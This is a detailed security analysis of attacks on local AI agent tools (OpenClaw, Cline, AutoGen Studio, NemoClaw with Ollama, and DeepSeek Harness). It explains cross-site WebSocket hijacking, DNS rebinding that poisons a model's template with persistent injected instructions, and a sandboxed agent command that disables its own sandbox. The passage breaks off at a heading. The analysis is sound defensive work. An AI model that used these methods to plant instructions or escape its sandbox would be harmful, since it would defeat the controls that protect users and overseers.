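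An attacker who got this far had administrator rights. They could talk to the agent, read its past conversations, change the configuration and schedule tasks that would continue after the victim closed the page. The gateway hid stored secrets when a client read the configuration, but the attacker could ask the agent to search the user's files or messages for other secrets. They could also send commands to paired devices. Those devices had their own rules about which commands to allow, but an administrator could change these through the API too, so ClawJacked raised the same problem as the first attack. Oasis Security demonstrated only guessing the password and exchanging messages with the agent.

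Oasis Security makes the danger sound more general than it was. It says any website could take over a developer's agent, and Luz adds that a password chosen by a human "does not stand a chance". OpenClaw's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-JMMG-JQC7-5QF4* (2026) republishes, seems fairer in calling the problem "serious, but conditional". The attack worked only if the victim used a password rather than a token, and Miggo's copy of the advisory adds that the password had to be guessable in a feasible number of attempts. At 300 guesses a second, a script would need about 22 years to try every combination of eight lowercase letters. But many people would choose a weak password for a service they believe nobody else can reach. The flaw has its own number, CVE-2026-32025, and OSV's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) gives it a severity score of 7.5.

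OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix within 24 hours of the report. The release notes, *npm openclaw 2026.2.25*, list a change for each weakness. The gateway now checks the origin of all clients that connect directly from a browser and limits their password guesses over loopback. It no longer pairs these clients automatically, except for the dashboard. The same release also requires a new device to complete pairing before it can use a shared token to claim operator rights, which affects attackers with a stolen token.

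The maintainers continued to reduce the special treatment of local connections. At the end of March, a beta release stopped the gateway from automatically authenticating certain callers on the same host and required the configured token instead (*npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*). In May, the notes to *npm openclaw 2026.5.12-beta.5* said that browser devices had to be paired explicitly. In versions before 2026.3.31, a client could bypass the limit on guesses with a fake device token, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026).

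### The Cline flaw and trust in local connections

Oasis Security found a simpler version of the problem in Cline, an open-source coding assistant. Cline's Kanban feature, a board on which developers assign tasks to agents, ran a WebSocket server on loopback port 3484. The server did not check the origin of connections or require a password or token. When a page connected, the server sent it the developer's project paths, task descriptions and conversations with the agent, followed by live updates. These included the identifiers of active sessions, which the page could use to open a second connection and type into an agent's terminal as if it were the developer. The attacker could execute code only if a task was running, but did not have to turn off approval prompts because Cline skipped them by default. The flaw, CVE-2026-44211, has a severity score of 9.7. *Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026)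 lists 0.1.66 as the fixed version.

The developers of both products assumed that a connection over loopback came from the user or one of the user's tools. OpenClaw's gateway originally required a token but did not check which site a connection came from. It later checked some origins, but still relaxed its limits on guessing and pairing for local callers. Cline's server relied entirely on this assumption. Layani told TechNadu, in *How a Cline Vulnerability Exposed a Growing AI Agent Security Gap*, that the design depended on only the local interface ever connecting to the local server.

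The assumption overlooks the user's browser. Luz describes two conflicting ways to judge a connection from the browser. A web developer would judge it by its origin, which is a stranger's site, while a network engineer would judge it by its source address, which is the user's own computer. Both are correct, but only the origin shows who wrote the code that made the connection.

The same mistake appeared elsewhere in both products. GitLab lists an OpenClaw flaw in which the service that controls the sandbox's browser accepted unauthenticated requests over loopback. CraftedSignal reports that another Cline dashboard, Hub, did not check origins and skipped authorization if the user had not configured a secret.

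### Evidence of real attacks

Working demonstrations of these attacks are public, but there are no publicly documented victims. Ethiack published its full exploit code for CVE-2026-25253, and others have since released their own versions. An attacker would therefore have needed little skill to use the flaw against someone who had not updated.

In *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, a post for the security company Flare, Cheek (2026) claims that criminals exploited the flaw within days of OpenClaw's rise in popularity. But he links its CVE number to ClawHavoc, a campaign that disguised malware as useful add-ons and told users to run commands that installed it. That attack does not need the dashboard flaw, because it relies on users to install the malware. Cheek also counts more than 312,000 OpenClaw instances with the default port open to the internet, but this figure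 does not show how many of them attackers had broken into.

Vulnerability trackers disagree about whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Exploit-Intel's page *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows that the security company VulnCheck added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on February 19, the day Cheek's post appeared, so the post may have been the basis for the listing. OpenCVE (2026) shows that the flaw is not on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and puts the estimated probability of exploitation below 1%.

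The evidence of real attacks using ClawJacked is weaker still. OECD's *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that attackers exploited the flaw "in the wild", but this claim comes from a summary labelled as AI-generated that identifies no attacker or victim. Oasis Security describes only its own tests of this flaw and Cline's.

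The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because these attacks leave few traces. OpenClaw's gateway did not record failed guesses over loopback, and Cline's server did not log the origin of its connections. Layani notes that an attacker's commands would look the same as the developer's own in Cline's terminal history.

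## AutoGen Studio and attacks through the agent's own browser

The attacks on MCP Inspector and OpenClaw required a person to open the hostile page. On June 18, 2026, Microsoft disclosed an attack, which it named AutoJack, in which an agent opens the page. The target was AutoGen Studio, a graphical tool for building and trying out agents with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for multi-agent systems. According to Microsoft, a page loaded in the agent's browser could start any program on the developer's computer.

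Microsoft's description of the missing controls is detailed and mostly convincing. But its explanation of how the page passed an origin check does not match how browsers work, and its account of who had the vulnerable code is incomplete.

### A WebSocket that started programs

AutoGen Studio runs a web server on localhost, which the developer uses through a dashboard. Developers can give their agents tools by connecting MCP servers. AutoGen Studio, like the Inspector's proxy, often has to start these servers itself. Microsoft's AutoGen documentation page *autogen_ext.tools.mcp* defines such a server by the program to run and its arguments. The example server there gives an agent a headless browser, which has no visible window.

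The development version of AutoGen Studio had a WebSocket for these connections. A client encoded the MCP server's definition in the WebSocket URL, and AutoGen Studio started whatever program the definition named. There was no list of permitted programs, so the definition could name a shell instead of an MCP server. An attacker's page only had to open the connection, without sending any further messages or reading a reply.

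AutoGen Studio can require users to sign in through GitHub, Microsoft or Firebase, which should have prevented this. It enforces the login in middleware, code that runs before a request reaches its handler, but the middleware skipped the MCP paths. Microsoft explains that such middleware cannot screen WebSocket connections the way it screens ordinary requests, so the design left each WebSocket handler to check the user itself, which the MCP handler never did. Microsoft nevertheless told developers in its instructions for turning on authentication that all endpoints except the login ones would require it, and that WebSocket connections would need a token. Following these instructions protected the dashboard but left the MCP socket unprotected.

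Most developers probably had no login, since API Evangelist, a catalogue of APIs, lists authentication as experimental and disabled by default. The remaining protection was the origin check, the usual defence against cross-site WebSocket hijacking. Microsoft says the socket accepted only connections whose Origin header was localhost or 127.0.0.1.

### The page-summarising agent

To test the attack, Microsoft's researchers built a small application called Web Content Summarizer. The user enters an address, and the application passes it to MultimodalWebSurfer, an AutoGen agent that operates a headless Chromium browser, with an instruction to summarise the page. They also built a hostile page containing little except a script to open the WebSocket. AutoGen Studio was running on the same computer.

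Within seconds of the agent loading the page, the Windows calculator appeared on the desktop. AutoGen Studio had started it, so it ran under the developer's account. An attacker could instead have run a program that copied the developer's source code or access keys. The Hacker News notes that Microsoft presented the attack as research and reported no exploitation.

The script did not have to escape the browser's own sandbox, because it only opened a network connection, which the browser allowed. The README for Microsoft's AutoGen Studio describes the tool as a research prototype that is unsuitable for production, and encourages developers to run their agents' code in Docker. AutoGen's commit history shows that the maintainers made Docker the default for running commands in September 2025. But a container around the agent's code would not have stopped the attack, because it would not have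 covered the MCP server, which AutoGen Studio started itself.

### The unexplained origin check

A browser sets the Origin header to the origin of the page, regardless of who owns the browser or where it runs. Microsoft is therefore wrong to say that the origin check fails because anything the agent's browser loads "inherits the localhost identity" and so sends an acceptable Origin header. If the agent opened a page on an attacker's public site, headless Chromium would put that site in the header, and a check that accepted only localhost would reject the connection.

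Microsoft's own account contains most of this objection. Microsoft says the check would stop the attack if a person opened the hostile site in a tab, because the browser would report the site's origin. It also says a script in the agent's browser has the origin of "whatever the agent navigated to". Both statements are correct, and together they imply that the attack should have failed.

The agent's browser does share the developer's network position. Its connections come from the loopback address, so they would pass a source-address check like the one OpenClaw's gateway used when pairing new devices. Microsoft's explanation would make sense for that kind of check.

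The researchers may have served their page from localhost. Microsoft gives the page a public-looking address but also calls the demonstration "a controlled local proof of concept". A page on another local port might have passed the check, but that would not show that a page on the internet could pass it.

It is also possible that the check was missing or ineffective. Microsoft classifies the weakness as "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", and its shortened excerpt of the socket's code contains no comparison of origins. The entries in the list it prints also have no port numbers. In the demonstration, the dashboard was on port 8081 of localhost, so an exact comparison with the list would have rejected it. A comparison of only the start of the header would have accepted the dashboard, but also any attacker's site whose host name began with "localhost". The list may instead have belonged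 to the application's CORS settings, which do not protect WebSockets.

Independent accounts do not settle how the page got past the origin check. The Hacker News inspected two builds of the software and reported that the socket did not authenticate callers, but it repeats Microsoft's explanation for the origin check, as does Etairos.ai's *AutoJack*. Penligent, a security vendor, mentions the list without saying how the page got past it. Digital Magazin's *AutoGen Studio*, a German trade press article, says the socket had no origin check but gives no evidence from the code.

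If the check was missing, a page in the developer's ordinary browser could have carried out the same attack without any agent, at least until browsers began asking permission for local WebSocket connections. If the check worked as Microsoft describes, an attack from a page on the internet would have failed in both the developer's browser and the agent's.

Origin checks still work against pages in an agent's browser, but not against code that the agent runs outside it. Microsoft's explanation discusses the two together, listing browser tools alongside tools that run code, and could lead developers to conclude wrongly that origin checks are useless once an agent can browse. The attacker has to persuade the model to run code, but an attack through the browser needs only a page load.

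Other MCP software did lack the check. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026), an old WebSocket component in MCP's Python toolkit accepted connections without checking the Origin or Host header, affecting only developers who had added it to their own applications. Penligent describes a similar flaw in the Go toolkit, CVE-2026-33252, where a server without authentication accepted ordinary POST requests from any site. The server also didn't require a JSON content type, so a page could avoid the browser's preflight.

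### The two fixes

AutoGen Studio's maintainers changed the code on March 11, 2026, about three months before Microsoft published its account. A client now sends an MCP server's definition in a separate POST request. AutoGen Studio stores the definition under a random identifier, and the WebSocket accepts only that identifier. AutoGen Studio removes the stored definition when a client uses it and rejects identifiers it does not recognise.

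This should stop a hostile page even if the developer has no login, as long as AutoGen Studio chooses the identifier. The page would have to send the POST request and read the identifier in the reply, which the same-origin policy prevents unless the server's CORS settings allow it.

The maintainers also removed the MCP paths from the middleware's exceptions, so they now go through the normal login check. The authentication setting now works as documented, but the change doesn't protect developers who leave it off. The middleware still skips two other groups of paths, so AutoGen Studio needs separate checks wherever those paths lead to something sensitive.

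Neither change limits which programs AutoGen Studio can start. If authentication is off, a command in an agent's shell on the same machine could probably still send the POST request, read the identifier and open the WebSocket, because the same-origin policy does not apply to shell commands. Microsoft advises developers of other agent applications to keep a list of programs that may run as MCP servers, but the fixes do not include one.

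A list of allowed programs would also need to restrict their arguments. The example in AutoGen's documentation starts its server through npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages. If the list allowed npx with any arguments, an attacker could run their own package. A safer design would store complete, approved server definitions and let a client choose only among those.

### The pre-release builds on PyPI

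Microsoft says that the vulnerable socket was never part of a release on PyPI, the public Python package index, and that only people who built AutoGen Studio from source during a certain period were exposed. It cites an inspection of the current stable release, version 0.4.2.2, which found no trace of the MCP path in the release's 55 Python files.

The Hacker News downloaded two pre-release builds from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both. In each, the socket let the request specify which program to start and did not authenticate the caller. The maintainers had not withdrawn either build. According to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *autogenstudio*, the later build dates from July 23, 2025, so it was available for more than seven months before the fix and almost eleven months before the disclosure.

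The two accounts agree if "release" means a stable release. Python's installer, pip, ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so an ordinary installation was safe. But The Hacker News's evidence contradicts Microsoft's statement that only people who built from source were exposed. Microsoft also wrote that the middleware "in the version on PyPI" skipped the MCP paths. A search of version 0.4.2.2 found no mention of those paths, so Microsoft may have been describing one of the pre-releases.

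It is unclear how many people installed those builds, because pepy.tech's count of about 32,000 AutoGen Studio downloads in 30 days covers all versions. The fix was not on PyPI when The Hacker News published its article, so anyone who had installed one of the builds had to switch to the corrected source code on GitHub. The delay may reflect the state of the project, since Microsoft says in the main AutoGen README that the community now manages AutoGen and that new projects should use a different framework.

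### What changes when the browser belongs to an agent

Web pages in ordinary browsers could already reach local services before agents began browsing. Microsoft concludes that localhost "is no longer a trust boundary" once an agent can browse the web, but Penligent is more accurate in calling the assumption that localhost can be trusted "always incomplete". An agent makes attacks on local services easier to start and harder to notice.

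An attacker can influence which pages an agent opens in several ways. Microsoft mentions a comment planted on a legitimate news site, an instruction injected into something the agent read earlier, and a page that a user asks the agent to summarise.

The browser runs the hostile page's script while loading the page, and the script opens the connection, so the attack works even if the model follows no instructions on the page. Digital Magazin describes a different attack, in which hidden text gets the agent to call a local tool. That attack is plausible, but Microsoft did not demonstrate it. The difference matters because Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a filter that looks for injected instructions, might catch text that sends the agent to the page but, as Microsoft acknowledges, does not intercept the script that runs there. If the user supplied the address, there may be no injected instruction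 to find.

The agent's browser may also load the page without anyone seeing it. A person might close a suspicious tab or refuse a browser's request for permission to contact local services, but a headless browser has no visible window, and its response to such a request depends on how the developer configured it. The calculator in Microsoft's demonstration was easy to notice because it opened a window on the desktop, but an attacker's program could run without opening one.

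Microsoft describes the agent as a confused deputy. The agent's browser gave the attacker's script access to the loopback network, and AutoGen Studio then used its own authority to start a program for that script. The socket required no password or cookie, so removing the developer's cookies from the agent's browser would protect the developer's online accounts but would not affect this attack.

### Separating the agent's browser from the developer

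Microsoft recommends that an agent browse under a different identity from the developer's, using a separate operating-system user, a container or a virtual machine. These options do not protect equally well against AutoJack.

Running the browser under a separate user account would restrict its access to the developer's files, but would not normally stop the attack, because programs run by different users on one machine share the same loopback network. The browser could still connect to AutoGen Studio, which would start the attacker's program under AutoGen Studio's own account. Microsoft also recommends running AutoGen Studio under an account with few privileges, which would limit the damage.

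Running the browsing agent in a virtual machine, or in a container with its own network, can block the connection. Localhost then refers to the virtual machine or container rather than to the developer's computer, so the script would find no AutoGen Studio there. This works only if AutoGen Studio runs outside and the agent's environment has no other route to it. The Hacker News therefore advises developers to put AutoGen Studio and the browsing agent in separate containers or virtual machines. If both run in the same one, the attack still succeeds, although the attacker's program can reach only what is inside.

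Some of Microsoft's other advice, such as binding AutoGen Studio to loopback and blocking outside traffic to its port, addresses attacks from other computers. Microsoft also suggests an authenticated reverse proxy, which checks the user's login before passing requests to AutoGen Studio. This helps only if the browser cannot connect to AutoGen Studio directly. If AutoGen Studio still listens on its usual loopback port, a hostile page can bypass the proxy.

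## NemoClaw and DNS rebinding against a host service

NVIDIA released NemoClaw, the OpenClaw wrapper that Pirch and colleagues tested, in March 2026. It runs the agent inside a sandbox called OpenShell. On August 25, 2026, researchers at Oasis Security disclosed that a web page in the user's own browser could still plant lasting instructions for the agent. The page attacked the server that ran the agent's language model, which was on the host, outside the sandbox. The flaw, CVE-2026-65105, has a severity score of 8.1. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) says that nobody had reported an attack using it by the day of disclosure.

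### Why the model server listened on every interface

NemoClaw can use a cloud model or run one on the user's own hardware, which keeps code and prompts off other companies' servers. For local models, it can use Ollama, a popular open-source program that loads language models and answers requests over HTTP on port 11434. In *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, Itach and Luz (2026) trace the flaw to the connection between the sandbox and this server.

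OpenShell runs each sandbox in a Docker container, where 127.0.0.1 normally means the container itself. A program in the container has to reach the host through another address, such as the host's address on Docker's virtual network. But Ollama listens only on the host's loopback by default, so it doesn't receive connections to that address.

NemoClaw got around this by starting Ollama on 0.0.0.0, meaning all of the machine's addresses. The sandbox could then reach Ollama, but so could every other device on the same office or home network. NemoClaw's installer displayed a message that Ollama was on localhost, which was true but could easily give the impression that it was only there.

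Ollama does not require a password or token, but it has two checks meant to keep out web pages. The origin check accepts a request if its Origin header is on a list of allowed origins, matches the Host header, or is missing. The Host check accepts only names that normally refer to the local machine or network: localhost, the computer's own name, and names ending in .localhost, .local or .internal.

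Ollama skips the Host check whenever it listens on an address other than loopback, plausibly because a server that other computers use may have a hostname that isn't known in advance. NemoClaw therefore switched off the Host check when it changed the address, and the origin check alone cannot stop DNS rebinding.

### DNS rebinding step by step

Suppose an attacker owns the host name weather.example and runs its DNS server. The victim opens a page at weather.example on port 11434. The DNS server returns the public address of the attacker's web server, and the browser loads the page from there.

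The attacker sets the DNS answer to expire quickly, so the browser soon has to look up the name again. This time the DNS server answers with 127.0.0.1. When the page then sends a request to weather.example on port 11434, the browser delivers it to Ollama on the victim's computer. The scheme, host name and port have not changed, so the browser treats Ollama as part of the attacker's site. It does not send a preflight, and it lets the page read the reply.

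The table compares these requests with an ordinary cross-site request, which the page sends to localhost without rebinding.

| Request from the page | Host header | Origin header | Origin check | Host check, if active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary POST to localhost | localhost:11434 | http://weather.example:11434 | rejects | accepts |
| GET after rebinding | weather.example:11434 | none | accepts | rejects |
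| POST after rebinding | weather.example:11434 | http://weather.example:11434 | accepts | rejects |

When Origin and Host match, Ollama treats the page as one it served. After rebinding, the match shows only that the browser used the same name for the page and the server. OpenClaw's later origin check has a similar rule. The GET request passes instead because browsers normally leave out the Origin header when a page sends a GET request to its own origin.

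The Host check would have refused both rebinding requests because weather.example is not a name Ollama recognises. It would not stop a program outside a browser, which matters in the DeepSeek Harness case.

The attacker has to serve the page on port 11434 because an origin includes the port. The page also has to use plain HTTP, because with HTTPS the browser would expect an encrypted connection and a valid certificate for weather.example after the switch, and Ollama would provide neither.

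Luz told The Hacker News that the researchers tested the whole attack on macOS with Firefox. Browsers' permission prompts for local addresses should now make the attack harder, but Firefox turned them on for all users only in July 2026, and the test may have been earlier. The prompts also don't stop another computer on the same network from connecting directly to Ollama, which it could do without rebinding.

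### The 2024 flaw and an early warning

Ollama had this problem before. Doussot's *Technical Advisory* (2024), a report for the security company NCC Group, describes CVE-2024-28224, a DNS rebinding flaw that let a web page use Ollama's API and steal data from files on the computer. The flaw affected every platform and all versions before 0.1.29, which Ollama released in March 2024. Doussot recommended that Ollama accept only known names in the Host header, and according to Luz, Ollama added its Host check in response.

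NemoClaw's developers also had a warning almost five months before the disclosure. On March 31, 2026, *fix(security): bind Ollama to localhost instead of 0.0.0.0* (fdzdev, 2026) proposed changing NemoClaw's code and named DNS rebinding as one of the risks of the existing setting. Oasis Security later showed how much an attacker could do with DNS rebinding.

### Changing the model's template

With access to Ollama's API, the page could list the installed models, delete them, download others until the disk was full, or run its own prompts on the victim's hardware. The most serious attack was to change the template of the model the agent used.

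An agent's harness sends Ollama a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Every time the agent calls the model, Ollama converts this list into a single text using a template stored with the model. The template puts the messages in order and marks where each one begins and who sent it.

Itach and Luz first considered a simpler approach, in which an attacker adds instructions to the system prompt that Ollama can store with a model. This works against someone who talks to the model directly through Ollama, but OpenClaw sends its own system prompt with each request, which replaces the stored one.

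The template applies to whatever system prompt the agent sends. In the researchers' attack, the page read the existing template, added text that would appear at the end of every system message, and saved the result under the same model name. It left the parts that handle tools and ordinary messages unchanged, so the agent kept working normally.

The instruction therefore remains when the user starts a new conversation or rewrites the agent's system prompt. Replacing the sandbox wouldn't remove it either. NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server*, a guide to version 0.0.35, explains that when a user destroys a sandbox, NemoClaw unloads the model from the graphics card's memory but leaves the model's files on the disk. Any other program that uses the same model through Ollama also gets the altered template.

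An ordinary prompt injection reaches the model in a web page or email, where a filter may catch it. In this attack, Ollama adds the injected text to the system message, which models generally learn to treat as more authoritative than other input. A filter in the harness would not see the text, because Ollama adds it after the harness has processed the messages.

The owner could detect the change by requesting the model's template from Ollama's API and comparing it with a clean copy. Itach and Luz overstate the problem when they say that a client cannot detect the change, since they also note that the attacker's page obtained the original template through the same kind of request. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) recommends keeping known-good templates for this comparison, though few users would think to check.

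In the demonstration, the researchers asked the agent the same question before and after a browser visited the hostile page, and the second answer contained a marker from the planted instruction. They note that an attacker might plant worse instructions, such as telling the agent to insert vulnerabilities into code or recommend the attacker's packages. These attacks are plausible, but the demonstration does not show how reliably a model would follow such instructions over a long task.

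NVIDIA's severity score doesn't reflect this attack very well. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) shows that the score is based on an attacker on a neighbouring network, no action by the user, and no effect on integrity, which covers tampering with data. That describes a stranger on the same Wi-Fi who reads from Ollama or disrupts it. If the score were based on a web page that the user has to visit and a high impact on integrity, with everything else unchanged, the standard formula would give 8.8.

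### What the sandbox still contained

The attacker's page did not run code in the sandbox or break out of it, and OpenShell's rules on files, processes and network addresses still applied to a poisoned agent. For example, an instruction to read the user's private documents would fail if OpenShell didn't let the agent see them. These restrictions help against an agent that follows an attacker's instructions, however those instructions reached it.

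They do not stop the agent from misusing access its owner gave it. A coding agent may be able to change a company's source code, start its build system and post in its chat, and it needs a network connection to each of these. If it follows a planted instruction to add a vulnerability to the code, the change goes out through a connection the sandbox permits. It could also send private data out through a permitted destination.

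In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), Luz said that the potential damage from an AI system depends on what it is authorised to do rather than on how well it is isolated. This is fair for an agent with broad access to a company's systems. But it understates the value of isolation for an agent that works on one project and has no outside accounts, since the sandbox would confine most of the harm to that project.

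CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) records a sandbox escape in OpenShell for Linux, rated 9.9 for severity and published on the same day as the NemoClaw flaw. An attacker needs limited privileges to exploit it. Itach and Luz did not combine the two flaws, but a poisoned agent in an unpatched sandbox might be able to try the escape.

### Which versions are fixed

Accounts differ on which version fixed the flaw. According to eSecurity Planet, NVIDIA's security bulletin covers NemoClaw for Linux and lists versions through 0.0.25 as affected. The bulletin also associates the code change that fixes the flaw, f06796ff3, with version 0.0.25, so that version appears as both vulnerable and updated. eSecurity Planet advises administrators to check that their copy contains the change instead of relying on the version number. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux.

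Both could be right if NVIDIA fixed the problem in stages. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's local inference guide already describes Ollama listening only on loopback, with a proxy in front of it. The edition for 0.0.35 adds that NemoClaw also resets Ollama to loopback when it is started by systemd, which manages background services on most Linux systems. The earlier change may therefore have missed some Linux computers that ran Ollama as a service. This is an inference from the documentation, but it is a good reason to treat 0.0.35 as the minimum version on Linux. Mac users should do the same, since the bulletin's version numbers are for Linux and the researchers demonstrated the attack on a Mac.

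The bulletin does not make clear whether the problem is fixed on Windows, where NemoClaw runs in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). Users can run Ollama inside WSL or on Windows itself. For Ollama on Windows, NemoClaw still used 0.0.0.0 in version 0.0.35. In August, Luz said there was no fix for Windows, only a warning that NVIDIA had added in version 0.0.34.

NVIDIA has since changed this. Its current guide, *Set Up Ollama*, says that NemoClaw now installs or restarts Ollama on Windows with a loopback address. Before using Ollama, NemoClaw sends it a request with an untrusted name in the Host header and continues only if Ollama rejects the request with status code 403. This is a better test than reading the configuration because it checks whether the protection works. Anyone who set up NemoClaw on Windows before the change should run the setup again, as the old address may still be in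 their Windows settings.

### Giving a container one host service

The Windows design works because Docker Desktop gives containers a host name, host.docker.internal, and forwards connections to it to the host's loopback. Ollama can stay on loopback with its Host check on, and the check accepts the name because it ends in .internal. In the March 2026 proposal, fdzdev argued that loopback would be enough on Linux too. But with Docker's ordinary Linux engine, the equivalent name resolves to the host's address on the virtual network, where a service that listens only on loopback can't be reached.

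On Linux and macOS, NVIDIA therefore uses a proxy. Ollama stays on loopback, while the proxy listens on port 11435 on all interfaces and forwards only requests that contain a random token. NemoClaw stores the token in a file that only the user's account can read. The agent doesn't have the token. It sends its prompts to an internal address, and OpenShell adds the token as the request leaves the sandbox. A page that rebinds its domain name to the proxy can still connect, but it cannot supply the token. In version 0.0.35, the proxy returned the list of installed models without requiring the token. The current version requires it for every request.

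The token does not limit what an authorised caller can do. An agent needs Ollama only to answer prompts, not to create or delete models or change their templates. A proxy that forwards only requests for answers would protect the template even if an attacker took over the code in the sandbox.

The service could also listen on the address of Docker's virtual network instead of on all interfaces. Other devices on the office network then normally cannot reach it. The user's browser still can, because it runs on the host, so an attacker could rebind a name to that address instead of to 127.0.0.1. Ollama would not stop this, because it also skips its Host check when listening on that address. Moving Ollama into a second container has the same weakness on Linux, where the host can usually connect to a container's address even if the container publishes no ports. Both arrangements still need a token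 or a Host check.

A Unix socket avoids the problem because a web page cannot open one. It is a connection point that programs on the same machine open as a file, so the user can share that file with the container without opening a port. The socket is only as safe as the service behind it, so Docker's own socket is not safe to share.

### Rebinding rules for MCP servers

MCP servers that communicate over HTTP face the same attack. The November 2025 revision of the MCP specification requires these servers to validate the Origin header on every connection and return HTTP 403 if it is invalid. It also recommends that local servers listen only on loopback and authenticate their callers. Origin validation stops rebinding if the server compares the header with a fixed list of trusted origins, but a rebound page passes if the server only checks that Origin matches Host, as Ollama does. The rule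 also doesn't cover requests without an Origin header, including a rebound page's GET requests. A Host check would catch these.

The official MCP toolkits for Python and TypeScript can check both headers, but until December 2025 developers had to turn this protection on themselves. The toolkits' standard set-up functions have since turned it on automatically for servers that listen on localhost, but not for those that listen on 0.0.0.0, because the functions cannot determine which host names are legitimate. A developer who changes the address so that a container can reach the server must therefore supply the list of names. Otherwise the server will run without the check, as Ollama did under NemoClaw.

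## DeepSeek Harness and requests forged from inside the sandbox

DeepSeek Harness had the kind of Host check that Ollama lost under NemoClaw. The check blocked web pages that use DNS rebinding, as its developers intended, but it did not stop the agent, which could reach the control interface from inside its sandbox. Until DeepSeek fixed the harness on August 27, 2026, one shell command inside the sandbox could turn the sandbox off. An attacker needed only some text that led the agent to run that command, not a web page or browser. The flaw, CVE-2026-82533, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

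### What the sandbox covered

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the harness as a developer preview on August 13, 2026, according to Agentpedia, a site of programming guides. OX Security, which found the flaw, reports in *CVE-2026-82533* that the project had more than 215,000 GitHub stars within weeks. The user works in a browser dashboard, which sends commands to a control interface on loopback port 3080. The harness runs the agent's shell commands in a sandbox built with bubblewrap or Landlock on Linux, or with Seatbelt on macOS.

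By default, this sandbox let commands write only to the agent's workspace and temporary folders. It restricted nothing else. According to documentation quoted in The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026), "reads and network access are not confined". OX Security therefore overstates the protection when it describes the sandbox as keeping the agent from reaching beyond its workspace. Even with the sandbox on, an agent that followed an injected instruction could read the user's access keys and send them to a stranger. The escape also let the agent write wherever the user could, which an attacker might use to add a program that starts at every login and so keep access after the session ended.

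The harness also had approval prompts, but showed them only when a command requested wider access than the session already had.

### A check built for browsers

The control interface had no password or token. It accepted a request if the Host header contained a loopback address or a name the user had listed as trusted. Requests made after DNS rebinding carry the attacker's host name, so the interface rejected them. DeepSeek's developers knew the limits of this check. The Hacker News found a comment in the code saying that the check "is not an auth layer".

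Programs other than browsers set their own headers. OX Security sent the interface two requests from the same program that differed only in the Host header. The interface rejected the request with a foreign name and accepted the one with a local name.

A Host check also does not stop every attack from a browser, because an ordinary cross-site request to localhost passes it. Such a request might have done damage here, depending on details such as whether the interface accepted the content types that browsers send without a preflight. OX Security does not describe such an attack.

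VulnCheck, the company that assigned the CVE number, published an advisory on the flaw. *DeepSeek Harness &lt; 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing* says the server should have checked where the connection came from instead of checking the header. OX Security makes the same point. But that check would not have prevented the sandbox escape, because a command in the sandbox runs on the user's machine and its connection comes from loopback. The command also doesn't have to forge the header, because an ordinary command-line client that connects to a local address puts that address in the Host header by default.

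Forging the header matters for callers on other computers. The harness's command line refused to listen on all network interfaces, so a remote attacker could reach the control interface only if the user had forwarded its port, for example through an SSH tunnel, a code editor or a reverse proxy. The attacker could then operate the agent and download every stored conversation. Checking the connection's address would also usually fail to block this attack, because the tunnel or proxy runs on the user's machine and connects to the control interface over loopback.

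QiAnXin, a Chinese security company, published a separate notice about the remote attack. 凤凰网's *突发！DeepSeek Harness被曝存在极危漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in QiAnXin's version the attacker registers a false model provider with the harness and uses it to make the agent's tools run commands. The attacker's server presumably replaces the model and sends the tool calls, so the attacker doesn't need to manipulate a real model. The report also recommends authentication that doesn't depend on the Host header, which is better than checking the connection's address.

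### The shared network

The sandbox's second gap let commands inside it reach the control interface. On Linux, the harness used bubblewrap to give the agent's commands a separate process namespace but not a separate network namespace. On macOS, the Seatbelt profile allowed everything except file writes. On both systems, a sandboxed command could therefore reach the same services at 127.0.0.1 as the user's browser. The harness also gave the agent's shell the control interface's address and the current session's identifier, so the agent did not have to search for either.

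In OX Security's attack, the command asked the interface to switch the session to `danger-full-access` mode and stop asking for approval. The harness showed no prompt because it treated the request as a settings change, not as a command that needed wider access. The first command stayed restricted while it ran, but the harness started later commands without those restrictions. An attacker with a stolen OpenClaw token got around the container in much the same way.

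TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a taxonomy that scores a sandbox's file and network boundaries separately, from 0 for no enforcement to 4 for a structural barrier. A boundary scores 2 if the sandboxed process could not bypass it but an operator could reconfigure it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it once applied. The harness's file boundary on Linux would seem to deserve a 3 for any single command, but it did not reach 2 for the session as a whole because the sandboxed process could reconfigure it. The network boundary would score 0.

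A separate network namespace would have blocked this attack. On Linux, each network namespace has its own loopback interface, which connects only programs in the same namespace. Even with the right address, the agent's command would have failed to connect to port 3080 because nothing in its namespace was listening there. macOS has no network namespaces, but a Seatbelt profile can deny network connections.

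A new namespace also has no internet connection, but a coding agent usually needs to download packages and fetch source code. The harness therefore has to provide controlled internet access, such as through a proxy on the host. If the proxy connects to any address it receives, including the host's loopback, a command can reach the control interface through it. Docker Desktop's host.docker.internal would cause the same problem, since it forwards connections to the host's loopback. The Host check would not help in either case, because the command can set the Host header to "localhost".

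### What the matched test established

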